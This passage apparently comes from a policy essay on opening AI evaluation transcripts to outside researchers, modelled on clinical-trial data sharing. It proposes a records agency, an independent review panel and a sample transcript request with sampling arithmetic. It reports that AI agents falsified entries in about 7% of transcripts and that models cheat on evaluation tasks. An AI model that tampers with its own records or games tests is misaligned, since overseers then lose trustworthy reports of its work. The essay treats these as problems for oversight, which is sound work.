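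The volume of data is new. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If the average was 2 million tokens, each transcript would fill about 3,000 printed pages, and all 1,300 would fill nearly 4 million pages. The researchers who re-analyzed Study 329 couldn't finish reading a far smaller set of records. Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the team sometimes took a long time to notice. These agents ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. A secure workspace for transcripts therefore needs analysis software as well as the files, preferably with a choice of models from different companies.

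Unlike a patient in a clinical trial, an AI agent may be able to tamper with its own record. About 7% of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation contained entries that agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot. Companies can keep a second log that the agent can't reach, and reviewers can compare it with the agent's record.

### What each explanation recommends

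If outside pressure opened the trial data, the first step for AI is to create a public body that holds the records. Companies would have to give it the scores and transcripts from any test they cite to justify releasing a model, along with records of serious incidents. Amodei has called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that can block dangerous models, according to The Decoder. Such an agency could still keep the records secret, as the American drug regulator usually does, or suspend publication, as the European one did. A law would have to state what companies must submit and when others may see it.

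One objection is that a central store of hazardous transcripts would attract thieves. Legislators could instead make companies preserve the records for a fixed period and open them to inspectors on demand. Lawsuits could also lead to disclosure. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A settlement could require a public register of incidents, as New York's settlement with GSK required a register of trials.

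If data are shared to improve science, the priority is common formats and a workspace where researchers can combine records from several companies, which GSK's locked system didn't allow. Suppose four companies' models each fail 20% of the same 700-task benchmark. Each company sees 140 failures and can't easily tell hard tasks from broken ones. If the failures were unrelated, all four models would fail together on only about one task (0.2⁴ × 700 ≈ 1.1). If they all fail the same 60 tasks, engineers can check those first for faults, although some may simply be hard. No company can make this comparison with only its own data, so companies have a reason to share voluntarily.

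If companies opened trial data mainly to keep control of it, the important reform for AI is independent review. Without it, AI companies will continue to offer access, but will choose who gets it, what those people see and what they may publish. A panel that the companies neither appoint nor pay directly should make those decisions. A company could still object, but it would have to identify the passage and the specific harm, as drug companies must when they ask the European regulator for a redaction. The panel would publish every refusal with its reason. Funding the panel through a levy on all developers would leave it less dependent than a contract with one developer.

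### A model request for transcripts

Nobody outside a few invited organisations can now apply for a company's evaluation transcripts. If a platform like Vivli existed for them, a university team that wanted to follow up METR's result might submit this:

| Part of the request | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Do three companies' models rank differently when cheating counts as failure, as success, or not at all? |
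| Records | 4,000 runs from one named set of tasks, with marks, transcripts, prompts, scoring code and a list of missing runs |
| Not requested | Model weights, training data, conversations with users, and runs on biological or cyber-attack tasks |
| People | Five named researchers, with their funders and any work for AI companies |
| Workspace | One secure system with all three companies' runs and a choice of AI models to search them |
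| Method | A definition of cheating fixed in advance, and readers who don't know whose model they are judging |
| Publication | The team controls the conclusions; companies have 30 days to fix a weakness or ask for a specific redaction |

The prompts matter as much as a trial protocol does, because METR believes how instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats. The list of missing runs guards against a selection like the first 285 transcripts in the Hugging Face case.

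The team can't read 4,000 transcripts, so it would let software flag suspected cheating and check a sample by hand. Suppose the software flags 600 runs and is wrong about roughly 10% of them. To estimate that share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the team needs to read about

1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² ≈ 140

of the flagged runs. It should also read some of the other 3,400. If it reads 300 and finds no cheating, the true share is probably below 1% (3 divided by 300), so the software has missed at most about 34 cases. With 440 transcripts to read instead of 4,000, the project becomes possible for a small team.

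The platform would check the form and send it to the three companies, which would have five working days to object. The panel would decide within three weeks. If one company refused to take part, the platform would publish the company's name and reason, and the team could compare the other two.

A rival laboratory could submit the same request. The drug platforms would probably reject a rival's request, but with AI evaluation data the panel could grant part of it. The panel could release the scores and the cheating labels, which would help the rival fix its own tests, and withhold the chain of thought, which the rival could use to train a competing model.
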